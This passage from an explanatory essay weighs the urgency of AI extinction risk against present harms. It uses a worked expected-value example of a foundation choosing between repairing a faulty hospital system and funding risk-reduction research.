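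Time is the most disputed of these. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic and a war in Ukraine were already under way. It added that researchers and executives who thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone should call for an end to those systems, not try to make them safer. But preparations for a later danger may have to start now. *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* observes that investors are paying enormous sums to make AI more capable, while nobody is putting tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses. That spending makes it more likely that smarter-than-human AI will arrive early, but we can't infer a date from it. Present harms also need prompt action, since a patient whom the software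 overlooks this month may be dead by next month.

A foundation with $10 million might receive two proposals. The first would repair a hospital system that overlooks seriously ill patients, and would certainly save 100 lives. The second is research that, if it succeeds, would lower the probability of human extinction by one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, success would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

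If the project has a one-in-100 chance of success, it saves 8,000 lives on average, which is more than the repair is certain to save. If the chance is one in 100,000, it saves eight on average, and the hospital should get the money. The project and the repair save the same number on average if the chance is one in 8,000. Estimates of that chance have to account for everything that could make the project useless, including the possibilities that superintelligence isn't dangerous, that the researchers find nothing, and that developers ignore what they find.

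Some people would choose the hospital even if the research had only a one in 100 chance of achieving anything, because it would most likely achieve nothing. They might also argue that the hospital is wronging its patients, who are entitled to a repair even if the money could save more lives elsewhere. That is a good reason for somebody to pay for the repair, but the foundation need not be the one to pay. A court could make the company that sold the faulty system pay, and the foundation could then spend its $10 million on the research.
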